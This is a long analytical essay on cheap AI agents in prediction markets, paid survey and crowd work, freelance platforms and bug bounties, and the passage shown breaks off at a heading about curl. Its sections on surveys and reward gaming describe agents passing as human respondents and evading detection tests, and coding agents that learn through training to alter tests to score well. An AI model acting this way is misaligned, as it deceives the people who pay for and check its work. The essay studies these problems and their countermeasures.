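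A person whose research costs $20 wouldn't research the question, but an agent whose run costs 50 cents would. To make the person's research worthwhile, the sponsor would have to raise the market's liquidity parameter, b, from $100 to about $1,000, which would raise the sponsor's maximum loss from $69 to $693. A b of $25 is just enough for the agent and limits the sponsor's loss to $17. Agents could therefore make it affordable to run markets on minor questions, such as whether a particular bridge will reopen on time.

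Hanson's rule also has some experimental support. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The experiment randomly assigned people to a scoring-rule market or an order book, and the scoring-rule market was more accurate.

### Why a thousand similar agents add little

The argument for cheap research assumes that each agent contributes something new. Suppose n forecasts each have an error variance of s², and any two of them have errors with correlation r. The average of the forecasts then has an error variance of

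s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, the second term approaches zero but s²r remains. If each agent's typical error is 10 percentage points and r is 0.5, averaging ten agents' estimates gives a typical error of 7.4 points, and averaging a thousand only reduces it to 7.1. Ten people with a typical error of 15 points each, but a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors, would do better, at 6.5 points. These values are illustrative, but agents that use the same model and read the same news could easily have highly correlated errors.

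The quality of AI forecasters matters as well as their variety. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI forecasters almost matched a team of ten professionals. A team of all 274 AI forecasters trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question.

A market does more than average opinions. Once the first agent moves Hanson's price from 50% to 60%, a copy with the same forecast has nothing left to earn, so operators have a reason to look for something different. But copies also have a reason to race to trade first, and the winner may be whichever has the fastest connection.

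We also cannot rely on a better-informed person to correct a mistake that the agents share. With b at $100, correcting a price that is wrong by 7 points earns about $1 on average, which is too little to be worth most people's time. Correcting the same error would be well worth the effort in a national election market with millions of dollars at stake.

### How much trading is automated

Published counts of bots differ mostly because they use different definitions. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino, Bloomberg) counts as a bot any Polymarket wallet that averaged 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 in total since early 2025. The 1,000-trade threshold works out to about two trades a day, which a keen person could easily make by hand. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg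 Finds* gives the resulting shares. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026), from the data company Dune, uses a stricter test, and Bitquery's is stricter still.

| Count | What makes a wallet a bot | Share of wallets | Share of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverman and colleagues | 50 trades per active day, or 1,000 in all | 5% | 75% of volume |
| Armani | 1,000 trades in a month, over at least 10 days | Not given | 55–62% in 5- and 15-minute markets, 31% in markets of four hours or more |
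| Bitquery | Orders in all 24 hours of a day, typically under a minute apart | 0.5% | 63% of trades, 28% of money |

The often-repeated claim that bots make up 30% of Polymarket is therefore about right for the money traded but far too high for the number of wallets. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) gives another popular figure, that 14 of the 20 most profitable wallets are bots. It attributes this to a "simple review" of the leaderboard and doesn't explain how the reviewer recognised a bot, so it's hard to give the figure much weight.

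Automated trading is heaviest where forecasts matter least. Traders that Bitquery classifies as machines account for 55% of the money in the last 15 minutes before a market settles, but only 16% when more than a week remains. Many of the fastest markets ask whether bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes, which few people need a public forecast of. When people look up the odds of an election months away, they see a price set mostly by slower traders.

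However, those slower traders may include agents. An agent that researches for an hour, buys once and waits for the election would pass as a person under all three tests. The counts work well for fast programs, but nobody has published a reliable count of agents that forecast.

### Profits from speed and profits from forecasting

Many bots trade without forecasting anything. If "Yes" costs 55 cents and "No" costs 40, a bot can buy both for 95 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. This is arbitrage, or profiting from prices that contradict each other. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made $39.6 million this way on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. The most successful account made about $2 million from 4,049 transactions.

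Almost all of that money came from contradictions within a single market. Saguillo and colleagues also used a language model to look for separate markets that depended on each other, such as one on who would win the presidency and another on the margin of victory. Traders had earned only about $95,000 from the linked election markets. So traders made far more from arithmetic and speed than from the kind of reasoning that language models do better than simple scripts.

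Other bots trade on news from elsewhere. Chepkova describes a wallet that reportedly turned $300 into more than $400,000 in a month by watching cryptocurrency exchanges and buying on Polymarket before its prices caught up. Both strategies make prices more consistent, and the second also makes them a few seconds more current, but neither adds information that wasn't already available.

According to Silverman and colleagues, bot-like wallets have made $131 million as a group since early 2025, and everyone else has lost the same amount. Most individual bots lost money, but 823 accounts made more than $100,000 each. The finance professor Joshua Della Vedova, whose definition of a bot they used, found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots did. The ordinary traders lost money because they bought late and paid too much. A trader who buys at 95 cents is usually right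 but earns only 5 cents each time, and a wrong pick loses 95 cents.

Traders' success seems to depend more on whether they post offers or accept them than on whether they are machines. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that successful traders mostly posted offers, while unsuccessful ones mostly accepted them. The top 1% of profitable accounts made 76.5% of all profits.

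More recent figures are worse for the bots. In markets that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026, the wallets Bitquery identified as machine-run lost $473,000 before fees and $2.8 million after them, while everyone else gained $772,000 before fees and lost $3.9 million after. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) similarly finds that among accounts with at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% made that much. Both periods are short, and Bloomberg's total includes a year in which Polymarket charged no trading fees. Bots clearly took a lot of money from people in 2025, but it's less clear that they still do.

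### How good AI forecasters are

AI forecasters have improved quickly. Their accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better, and a 60% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.16. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people, scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 (Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

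By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and the institute had to adjust for the different questions that the AI systems answered later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares continuously improving AI systems with human forecasts made two years earlier. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair.

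Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI forecaster.

A forecaster can improve a market only by knowing something the price doesn't already reflect. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts from ForecastBench with market prices. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price on the day the forecasts were due, and none was reliably better. That comparison is slightly harsh on the forecasters, because the prices in their instructions were ten days older. But even against the older prices, three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did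 no better than copying those prices would have. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

ForecastBench also ran its own basic models with and without the market price. On its 100-point index, where always answering 50% earns 50 points, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse on average. An agent that only copies the price has no reason to trade, so it does a market little harm. If an agent adds its own noise to the price and trades on the result, it will lose money to better traders.

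Some AI agents may already forecast well enough to profit. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander says he believes the founders who report large profits from AI forecasting on Kalshi and Polymarket. Their reports may well be true, but founders whose agents lost money have less reason to talk about it.

### False volume and manipulated outcomes

A trader with two accounts can sell shares from one to the other without taking any risk. This is called wash trading, and it makes a market look busier than it is. Polymarket users had a reason to do it because they expected the company to give a new cryptocurrency to active traders. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for wallets that kept closing their positions and traded mainly with other wallets that did the same. By this test, nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume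 up to October 2025 was probably wash trading, with a peak of nearly 60% in December 2024.

Narrower tests give lower figures. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applies the same method to a smaller set of markets and flags 13.8% of the shares traded. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counts only direct self-trades and immediate round trips, and finds a median of about 1% across 600 markets. That is a minimum, since anyone with a few extra wallets can avoid these patterns.

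Wash trading needn't move the price, but it misleads people about how much to trust that price. Readers tend to take high trading volume as a sign that many people agree on the odds. Polymarket's home page also listed markets by recent volume, so wash trades could bring a market more attention.

Moving the price itself is cheap in a small market. Under Hanson's rule with a b of $100, making a 50% chance look like 60% costs a manipulator about $2 on average. But anyone who pushes the price back earns that $2 on average, and agents make it worthwhile to watch even small markets. To keep a false price up for a month, the manipulator would have to pay again after every correction. In this respect, cheap agents should make prices more trustworthy, provided they don't all mistake the manipulator's trade for news.

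Traders can sometimes make more money by changing an outcome than by predicting it. A five-minute bitcoin market pays according to whether the price of bitcoin rises in that time. If the price is close to where it started, someone with a lot of "up" shares could buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to push it higher. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds signs of manipulation mainly in the bitcoin contracts, which have the most money to win. Polymarket's short-term cryptocurrency markets together traded $30 million to $40 million a day by March 2026.

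Other outcomes depend on a vote. On Polymarket, somebody proposes an answer, which stands unless someone disputes it in time. If someone does, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote. Saguillo and colleagues warn that a few large holders have much of the voting power. An honest vote can also go wrong if the question doesn't fit what happened. At the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title, but Polymarket's rules allowed only one winner. Forecasters in such markets therefore have to predict the ruling as well as the event.

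Insider trading can make prices more accurate, at the expense of traders who lack the inside information. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Jeff Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's Super Bowl plans at a university fraternity event and fraternity members bet on Kalshi that Bezos wouldn't attend. The price of "Yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos didn't attend.

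### Fees, delays and identity checks

Polymarket began charging takers fees on 7 January 2026, at first on short-term cryptocurrency contracts and some sports. Armani puts the revenue at $23.7 million in the first 83 days and says Polymarket returned 20% to 25% of it to makers. Fees make wash trading expensive because the trader pays on every trade and gets at most part of the money back.

Trading fees also make honest corrections less profitable. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged takers $0.07 × P × (1 − P) per share, where P is the price in dollars, so a 50-cent share cost an extra 1.75 cents. At that rate, the agent that moved Hanson's price from 50% to 60% would pay about 70 cents out of its expected profit of $2, and would still come out ahead after paying 50 cents for its run. If the right price were 55%, the expected profit would be only about 50 cents and the fee would be 35 cents.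 The remainder wouldn't cover the cost of the run, so the agent would leave the error alone.

A short delay before orders take effect would be more selective, because it would reduce the reward for speed without penalizing accurate forecasts. Suppose bitcoin jumps and a bot tries to buy "up" shares at the old price. A two-second wait gives whoever posted the offer time to withdraw it. Someone who plans to hold shares until an election wouldn't notice the wait.

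Polymarket didn't require identity checks when Sirolly and colleagues wrote in January 2026. It had blocked wallets from trading with themselves since 2023, but a trader can get around that by using a second wallet. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, has to verify its customers' identities. It has punished a candidate who bet on his own race and a media employee who traded on unpublished content. Identity checks wouldn't have stopped the fraternity members, who could all have used accounts in their own names.

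### Will people keep trading against machines?

A year ago, about three-quarters of Polymarket's trading volume involved no round-the-clock bot on either side. By August 2026, Bitquery put that share at just over half. Fewer than 4% of the wallets that arrived in February were still trading six months later. Some of these traders may have given up, while others may have come only for the Super Bowl, and new traders have kept arriving. Pew puts the combined volume of Polymarket and Kalshi at nearly $24 billion a month as of April.

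Many people also lose too little to mind. The typical account in Pew's sample lost less than $2 over six weeks, which is cheap entertainment. People buy lottery tickets on much worse terms, so they may well keep betting against AI agents even if they expect to lose.

The Jerusalem Post describes a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in which about 3% of traders caused most of the price changes that brought in new information. Another 67% were "unlucky or unskilled losers" whose money largely went to the better-informed. One of the researchers writes in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the accuracy comes from this informed minority. If so, prices could stay accurate with far fewer people trading, but only while somebody keeps paying the minority.

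Bartlett and O'Hara use 41.6 million Kalshi trades to show how market makers cover their losses to insiders. In markets about a single person or company, where insiders are most likely to know the answer, makers earn 16.34 cents a share on the 63.4% of shares they win and lose 23.13 cents a share on the rest, for an average profit of about 1.9 cents a share. They profit despite the insiders because takers pay too much for "Yes", so "Yes" prices in these markets are systematically too high. The overpayment has grown along with Kalshi, so competition among bots hasn't removed it.

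If the optimistic bettors left, market makers would have to charge more for each trade or stop posting offers. Informed traders would then have fewer people to trade with and less reason to do research. Agents alone wouldn't necessarily replace the lost trading, because if they all read the same news and reach the same forecast, none of them has a reason to take the other side of a trade.

At present, gamblers' losses pay for forecasts that everyone else reads for free, and the gamblers choose the questions. A sponsor who needs a particular forecast could instead pay for an automated market maker. Under Hanson's rule, with the liquidity parameter b set to $1,000, the sponsor would lose at most $693 on a yes-or-no question, and agents could earn that money by improving the price. A city could use this to forecast whether a new tram line will open on time, if it decided the answer was worth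 the money.

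## Can crowd work still buy human judgement?

A forecast of when a tram line will open is just as useful if an agent makes it, but a survey of who would ride the tram needs answers from people. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) gives the example of a shampoo survey, which an agent can answer fluently although it has never used shampoo.

In other crowd work, such as labelling the colour of the cars in 10,000 photos, only the output matters. But some jobs that look like labelling are closer to polling. A company that asks workers whether a comment is offensive, so that it can train a filter, usually wants to know how people react to the comment. Freelance work varies in the same way. A client who orders a logo only needs the logo to be good, but one who pays someone to try an app and describe what confused them needs a human's reaction.

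### How often AI supplies the answers

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives an early estimate of how often workers on Mechanical Turk used language models. The researchers had workers summarise the abstracts of 16 medical papers. Using keystroke records and a program that recognises machine-written text, they estimated that language models had helped with 33% to 46% of the summaries. Summarising is one of the easiest tasks to hand to a chatbot, so the figure is a poor guide to crowd work in general.

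In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, raised a different worry, that agents could answer surveys with no person involved. He built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers insert to catch careless respondents. In his abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he calls the threat to online surveys "potentially existential".

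In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that filling in one survey is much easier than getting into a panel, a standing pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. They point out that companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each account from survey to survey, so an operator would have to keep the account's history believable. One of the five critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

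Prolific also paid for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, an audit of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It puts agents at 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at 1% or less everywhere else. The flagged accounts were probably running old-fashioned scripts, because their answers were poor, while language-model agents did better than people on nearly every measure. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood says outsiders can't verify the audit because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool. That's a fair objection, though his critics make the same complaint about the code for his agent.

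University researchers have since run a study that doesn't depend on Prolific's tool. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on several agents. They kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did, then used them in surveys on seven platforms. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% on Prolific, 9% to 20% on five other platforms and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

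If agents always fail and people fail 2.4% of the time, a sample with failure rate f contains a share of agents

a = (f − 0.024)/(1 − 0.024).

This gives about 4% for Prolific and 40% for Mechanical Turk. Both estimates are rough because the samples had only 200 and 100 respondents, and Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. Real people who looked up or pasted answers could also have failed, which would make the estimates too high. The audit may have found fewer agents on Mechanical Turk partly because it recruited workers with high approval ratings.

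The best evidence on how often crowd workers consult a chatbot comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% had used it on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64% of those.

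| Source | Platform | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* | Mechanical Turk | Model helped with a summary | 33–46% of summaries |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Mechanical Turk | Tool detected an agent | 11–16% of respondents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | Failed at least one of five AI tests | 41% of respondents |
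| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific | Failed at least one of five AI tests | 6% of respondents |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | ChatGPT contributed to an answer | 1% of submissions |

The 1% figure could be too low. About three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't collect, and workers with something to hide may have been less willing to share their records. The data also stop in February 2026, before this year's much stronger agents. But they cover more than 127,000 studies, whereas most higher estimates come from a single task. For example, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

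Surveys that anyone can join through a public link are much more exposed. Podiatry researchers in Western Australia opened one in September 2025 and expected about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks, and in the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* reports that the team suspected AI had generated most of the responses.

Bad answers were common before agents, and many still come from people. CloudResearch's *AI Bots and the Real Threat to Online Research Data Quality* cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of online survey responses are fraudulent or unusable, mostly because of organised human fraud. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that apparent bots are often people abroad with poor English who want the payment. Litman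 also found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts. CloudResearch sells screening, so it benefits if buyers worry about fraud by bots or by people.

### What a few false respondents do to a result

How much damage AI respondents do depends on the question. Suppose a leaflet raises support for a policy by 0.40 standard deviations, and 10% of respondents are agents that ignore it. The measured effect is then 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, a difference that would rarely change a conclusion. One simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite had the same result.

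Survey estimates of rare opinions are easier to distort. If 2% of people hold some extreme view and 4% of respondents are agents that always say yes, the survey result will be almost 6%, about three times the true figure. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar distortion when they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After they removed everyone who had failed an AI test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

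### Paying when nobody knows the right answer

Buyers don't know all the correct answers in advance, so platforms have to judge workers' answers indirectly. One way is redundancy, which means asking several workers the same question and taking the majority answer. If each worker is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. If all five workers are copies of one model and give the same answer, the majority is still right only 70% of the time, even though the buyer sees unanimous agreement.

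Test questions avoid that problem because the buyer knows the answers to a few items and mixes them in with the rest. Someone who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight of ten yes-or-no tests right, while an agent that is right 95% of the time has a 99% chance. That's fine for labelling car colours, since the agent's labels are good, but a pollster needs to know who is answering, and test questions only measure accuracy.

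Researchers usually pay for any complete survey response that doesn't look careless. According to Sehgal and colleagues, they approved 99.6% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT and 99.7% of the rest. The researchers paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision had been made. Prolific's optional check for machine-written text covers only open questions, but about half of the submissions that involved ChatGPT included a choice, a rating or some other short fixed answer.

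A buyer can also pay a bonus whenever two workers agree. Two independent people who are each right 70% of the time are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. Two workers who run the same model can agree every time, including when the model is wrong.

This gives people a reason to stop using their own judgement. Suppose a share m of the other workers use one particular model, which is also right 70% of the time. A worker who thinks independently gets the bonus 58% of the time, whoever they're paired with. A worker who switches to the model gets it with probability

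m + 0.58(1 − m).

If a fifth of the others use the model, that comes to 66%, and the worker saves effort too. The advantage of switching grows as more workers switch.

### Peer prediction

Economists and computer scientists have designed better payment rules, called peer prediction, that reward a worker for an answer that helps predict what other workers say. A simple version compares how often two workers agree on the same question with how often their answers match on different questions. If half the right answers are "yes", two honest workers agree 58% of the time on the same question and match 50% of the time on different ones, so they earn a bonus for the extra 8 percentage points. Two lazy workers who always answer "yes" match 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

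The theory shows that, under certain conditions, an honest answer earns the most on average if the other workers are honest too. The standard proof assumes that, for any given right answer, workers' mistakes are independent of one another.

Copies of a model break this assumption. Their answers match 100% of the time on the same question and about 50% of the time on different questions, so they earn a bonus for the 50-point difference, six times as much as the honest workers. More sophisticated rules can have the same weakness. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, has a model predict one participant's answer twice, with and without seeing another participant's answer. The score measures how much seeing the other answer improved the prediction, and an exact copy of an answer predicts it better than almost anything else.

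If a buyer can guess which model the workers use, *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes collecting that model's labels too and rewarding only the agreement between workers that those labels don't explain. In the example, the buyer would look separately at the questions the model labels "yes". On these, workers who copy the model match 100% of the time, whether they are answering the same question or different ones, so their bonus disappears. Honest workers agree 58% of the time on the same question and about 51% of the time on different ones, so their bonus falls from 8 points to 7.

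The method works less well if workers use a model the buyer hasn't thought of, but different models make enough of the same mistakes that it should still catch some copying. It's also hard to explain to someone who earns a few cents an answer, and workers who don't understand why honest answers pay better may not give them.

### Freelance projects

Most freelance clients care about the output, and agents have become much better at producing it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, and measured how often reviewers judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure it reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

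That changes whether it's worth having an agent apply for jobs. Suppose a project pays $200 if the client is satisfied, and a run costs $20. The entry threshold is 10%, so at a success rate of 2.5% the operator would lose money on average, even after winning the job. At 41.3% the operator would make about $63 on average. If one application in a hundred wins the job, each application is worth about 63 cents, and an agent can write one for much less than that.

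The client then has a pile of polished applications and can't easily tell which applicants will do good work. The economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied this problem on the marketplace Freelancer.com in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Clients used to pay more for workers whose applications were clearly written for the job, since such applications took effort and tended to come from better workers, but they stopped doing so after language models arrived. In the economists' model of a market where applications no longer reveal anything, clients hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

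Marketplaces can charge for applications, as Upwork does by selling tokens that freelancers spend when they apply. A charge of $1.50 would stop the agent operator, whose applications are worth 63 cents each. A professional who wins one job in 20 and makes $90 on it would still profit, because each application is worth $4.50. The charge is hardest on newcomers, who may need 50 or 100 applications to win their first job.

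Prices have been falling since well before agents could finish whole projects. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT appeared, Upwork freelancers in the most exposed occupations, such as copy-editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. The study covers only the first months of chatbots that could draft text, so it probably understates agents' current effect on prices.

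A client can also skip the marketplace and run an agent directly, but has to be able to recognise bad work. Someone who can't tell whether a building plan is sound, for example, still needs an architect. At a 41.3% success rate, nearly six attempts in ten fall short of a professional's standard. Five attempts would include at least one good result 93% of the time if failures were independent, but the real figure is lower because some projects are beyond every current model. The client would also have to review all five attempts.

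### Verified panels and supervised answers

Pollsters and researchers can't accept an agent's output, so they need a way to keep agents out. Westwood, in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), argues that the technology to verify human participants exists and only the will to use it is missing. Prolific checks identity documents and promises buyers double their money back for any response in which it detects an agent. The refund promise gives Prolific a strong incentive to keep agents out, although Prolific also does the detecting.

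Verified panels cost more per answer but may be cheaper per usable answer, which costs the price per answer divided by the share of answers that are usable. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) puts the cost per good respondent at $8.26 for panels that recruit their own members and $74.43 for marketplaces that resell access to many suppliers. Bradley runs Prolific, one of the cheaper panels by this measure, and the figures depend on how strictly the audit behind them defined "good".

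Strict screening can make a sample worse. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of screening 11,114 people who took a survey in November 2024. By Pew Research Center's count, 82% passed trap questions, 52% passed CloudResearch's automated screening and 36% matched a voter registration record. Matching increased the error, even though it should be hard for fake respondents to pass, because it also removed real people who weren't registered to vote or wouldn't give their names.

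Tchernichovski and Jacoby also worry about undocumented workers and political minorities, who have good reasons to avoid an identity check. Online surveys were valuable partly because they reached these people. Proof-of-personhood credentials would reveal less about each person than an identity check does, but they can't show who wrote the answer.

Checks inside the survey are less intrusive. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of agents passed a video-based check. If 5% of those starting a survey were agents, that check would reduce their share to about 1%. Checks go out of date, though. Zhang and colleagues commissioned an agent from someone who knew all their tests, and the tests never caught it. But the agent took almost three times as long as a person and cost $6.23 to run, for a survey that paid $1. Running costs would have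 to fall by more than five-sixths for this to be profitable, which could happen fairly soon. If researchers vary their tests, such agents will remain more expensive to build.

Face-to-face interviews almost eliminate the problem, as *Public opinion trends in American society* notes about two long-running US surveys. They are far too expensive for most research, but a pollster could interview a few hundred people in person and compare their answers with those of several thousand online. Supervising paid crowd workers in an office would exclude many who rely on the work. Kauffman, for example, started on Mechanical Turk in 2015 because illness forced her to work from home.

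### Disclosure, pay and open use of agents

*Hybrid Panels* (2026) proposes letting survey panel respondents use AI if they disclose it, so that researchers can tell which answers came from AI. In a pilot survey about public transport on Prolific, 6% of participants said they used AI to write or choose answers, and 73% said they didn't use it at all. The rest said they used it for small language corrections, which rarely matter in a survey on that topic.

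But workers seem to underreport their AI use. When Sehgal and colleagues asked Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI on a study, 11% said yes. A method that hid individual answers raised this only to 14%. Yet about 63% of the workers surveyed use ChatGPT weekly, and 68% of the weekly users whose histories the researchers examined had used it on a study. If those users are typical of weekly users, at least 43% of all the workers surveyed had done so. They didn't necessarily lie, since many may have forgotten a single question they asked a chatbot two years earlier, but a disclosure rule would miss those cases too.

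Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), about 30% of workers on a summarising task used a language model when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut that by about half. But the summaries then left out more of the essential information, so a buyer who only wanted good summaries would be worse off.

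Higher pay is fairer to workers but doesn't by itself keep agents out. The agent that cost $6.23 to run would become profitable on a survey that paid $7. Workers in Sehgal and colleagues' data were also more likely to use ChatGPT on studies that paid more, even after adjusting for study length. Better pay could still help by making an account worth protecting. If a worker expects to earn another $500 from an account and has a 1% chance of losing it each time they use AI against the rules, cheating costs them $5 on average, so it isn't worth doing to save $2 worth of time. If they have no chance of losing the account, cheating costs them nothing. Paying for all 60 submissions that broke a ban comes close to removing that risk.

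Since a few people do most of the cheating, platforms could greatly reduce it by tracking accounts across studies. Without the 21 heaviest users, the share of assisted submissions in that sample would have been 0.4% instead of 1%. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest also checking whether answers across a whole survey become too similar, because copies of one agent vary less than people do. This could reveal a problem even when each response looks normal on its own.

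Buyers who only want correct labels should usually run a model themselves and pay people only to check its work. Suppose 10,000 photos need labels and people charge 5 cents per answer. Having three people label each photo would cost $1,500. A buyer could instead have a model label everything for perhaps $10, then pay $75 to have three people check each photo in a random sample of 500. If the model is wrong on 5% of the sample, its error rate on the full set is probably between 3% and 7%. The check is only informative if people actually look at the photos, so the buyer still needs workers it can trust, but for 1,500 answers instead of 30,000.

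## Do agents game payment rules more than people did?

People paid to check a model's labels can still copy their answers from another model. If copied answers earn as much as honest ones, this is reward gaming, which means raising what the payment rule measures without delivering what the sponsor wants.

Gaming a payment rule differs from both error and fraud. An agent that misreads code and reports a flaw that isn't there has made an error. Its operator is gaming the rule if they keep using the same prompt because the reports get past reviewers, whether or not the flaws are real. Fraud requires a person who knowingly lies for money, for example by inventing a proof. A researcher who finds one mistake affecting five pages of a website and files five reports has gamed the rule without lying.

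### How people gamed the rules

Under many bounty policies, several flaws with one underlying cause earn one reward, probably because some people split their reports to collect more. In 2022 HackerOne fired an employee who had read other people's reports on the platform and submitted duplicates to the same customers under a false name to collect bounties.

In contests, people submitted repeated entries to learn from their leaderboard scores. ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, let each team test its program twice a week. In 2015 the organisers found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had made about 200 tests in six months through at least 30 accounts, and barred the team for a year.

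The computer scientist Moritz Hardt showed that year that an entrant with no skill can raise a leaderboard score by repeatedly submitting guesses. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits 100 sets of random guesses, reverses every answer in the sets that score below half, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The combined entry will score about 60% on the leaderboard, but would score only 50% on new questions. Organisers therefore limit submissions and decide the final ranking on data that the leaderboard never used.

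### Instruction, training and selection

An agent can game a rule because its operator tells it to, because its training rewarded high scores, or because whatever passes review tends to get paid.

When people instruct agents to game payment rules, the problem is an old one, but the gaming now takes less work. Someone who used to exaggerate one report by hand can now ask an agent for fifty, all worded as alarmingly as possible. AMR (2026), a hacker who writes for Bugcrowd's blog, constantly sees people who have never found a flaw send dozens of reports to several programmes, and compares this to gambling. The odds look good to them because they lose nothing when a report is false.

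Training can teach agents to game rules even when the operator never asked for it. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a coding agent can get a high score by altering the tests, it will become more likely to alter them.

Selection requires no intent to cheat. If reviewers wrongly accept 1% of false reports, an operator who sends 1,000 of them gets ten payments. At $1,000 a payment and $2 a run, the operator spends $2,000 and receives $10,000, and may believe that all 1,000 reports were true.

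Payment also selects for reports that are more likely to pass review, even if no operator understands why they pass. Suppose reviewers accept 1% of the false reports from one prompt and 3% of those from another, perhaps because the second adds a confident paragraph about the damage an attacker could do. Each month, operators divide their runs between the prompts in proportion to what each earned the month before. If the second prompt starts with 10% of the runs, it will have 25% after one month, 50% after two and 75% after three.

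Wrong findings accumulate even when nobody is gaming the rules. In 2025 curl's team worked through 809 potential issues from two AI tools, and Stenberg reported in his weekly email of 17 October 2025 that about 15% were real problems. The other 690 or so were an ordinary by-product of the search. But someone who sent them to paying sponsors would have earned about seven rewards if 1% had passed review.

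### Exaggeration and variant mining at curl

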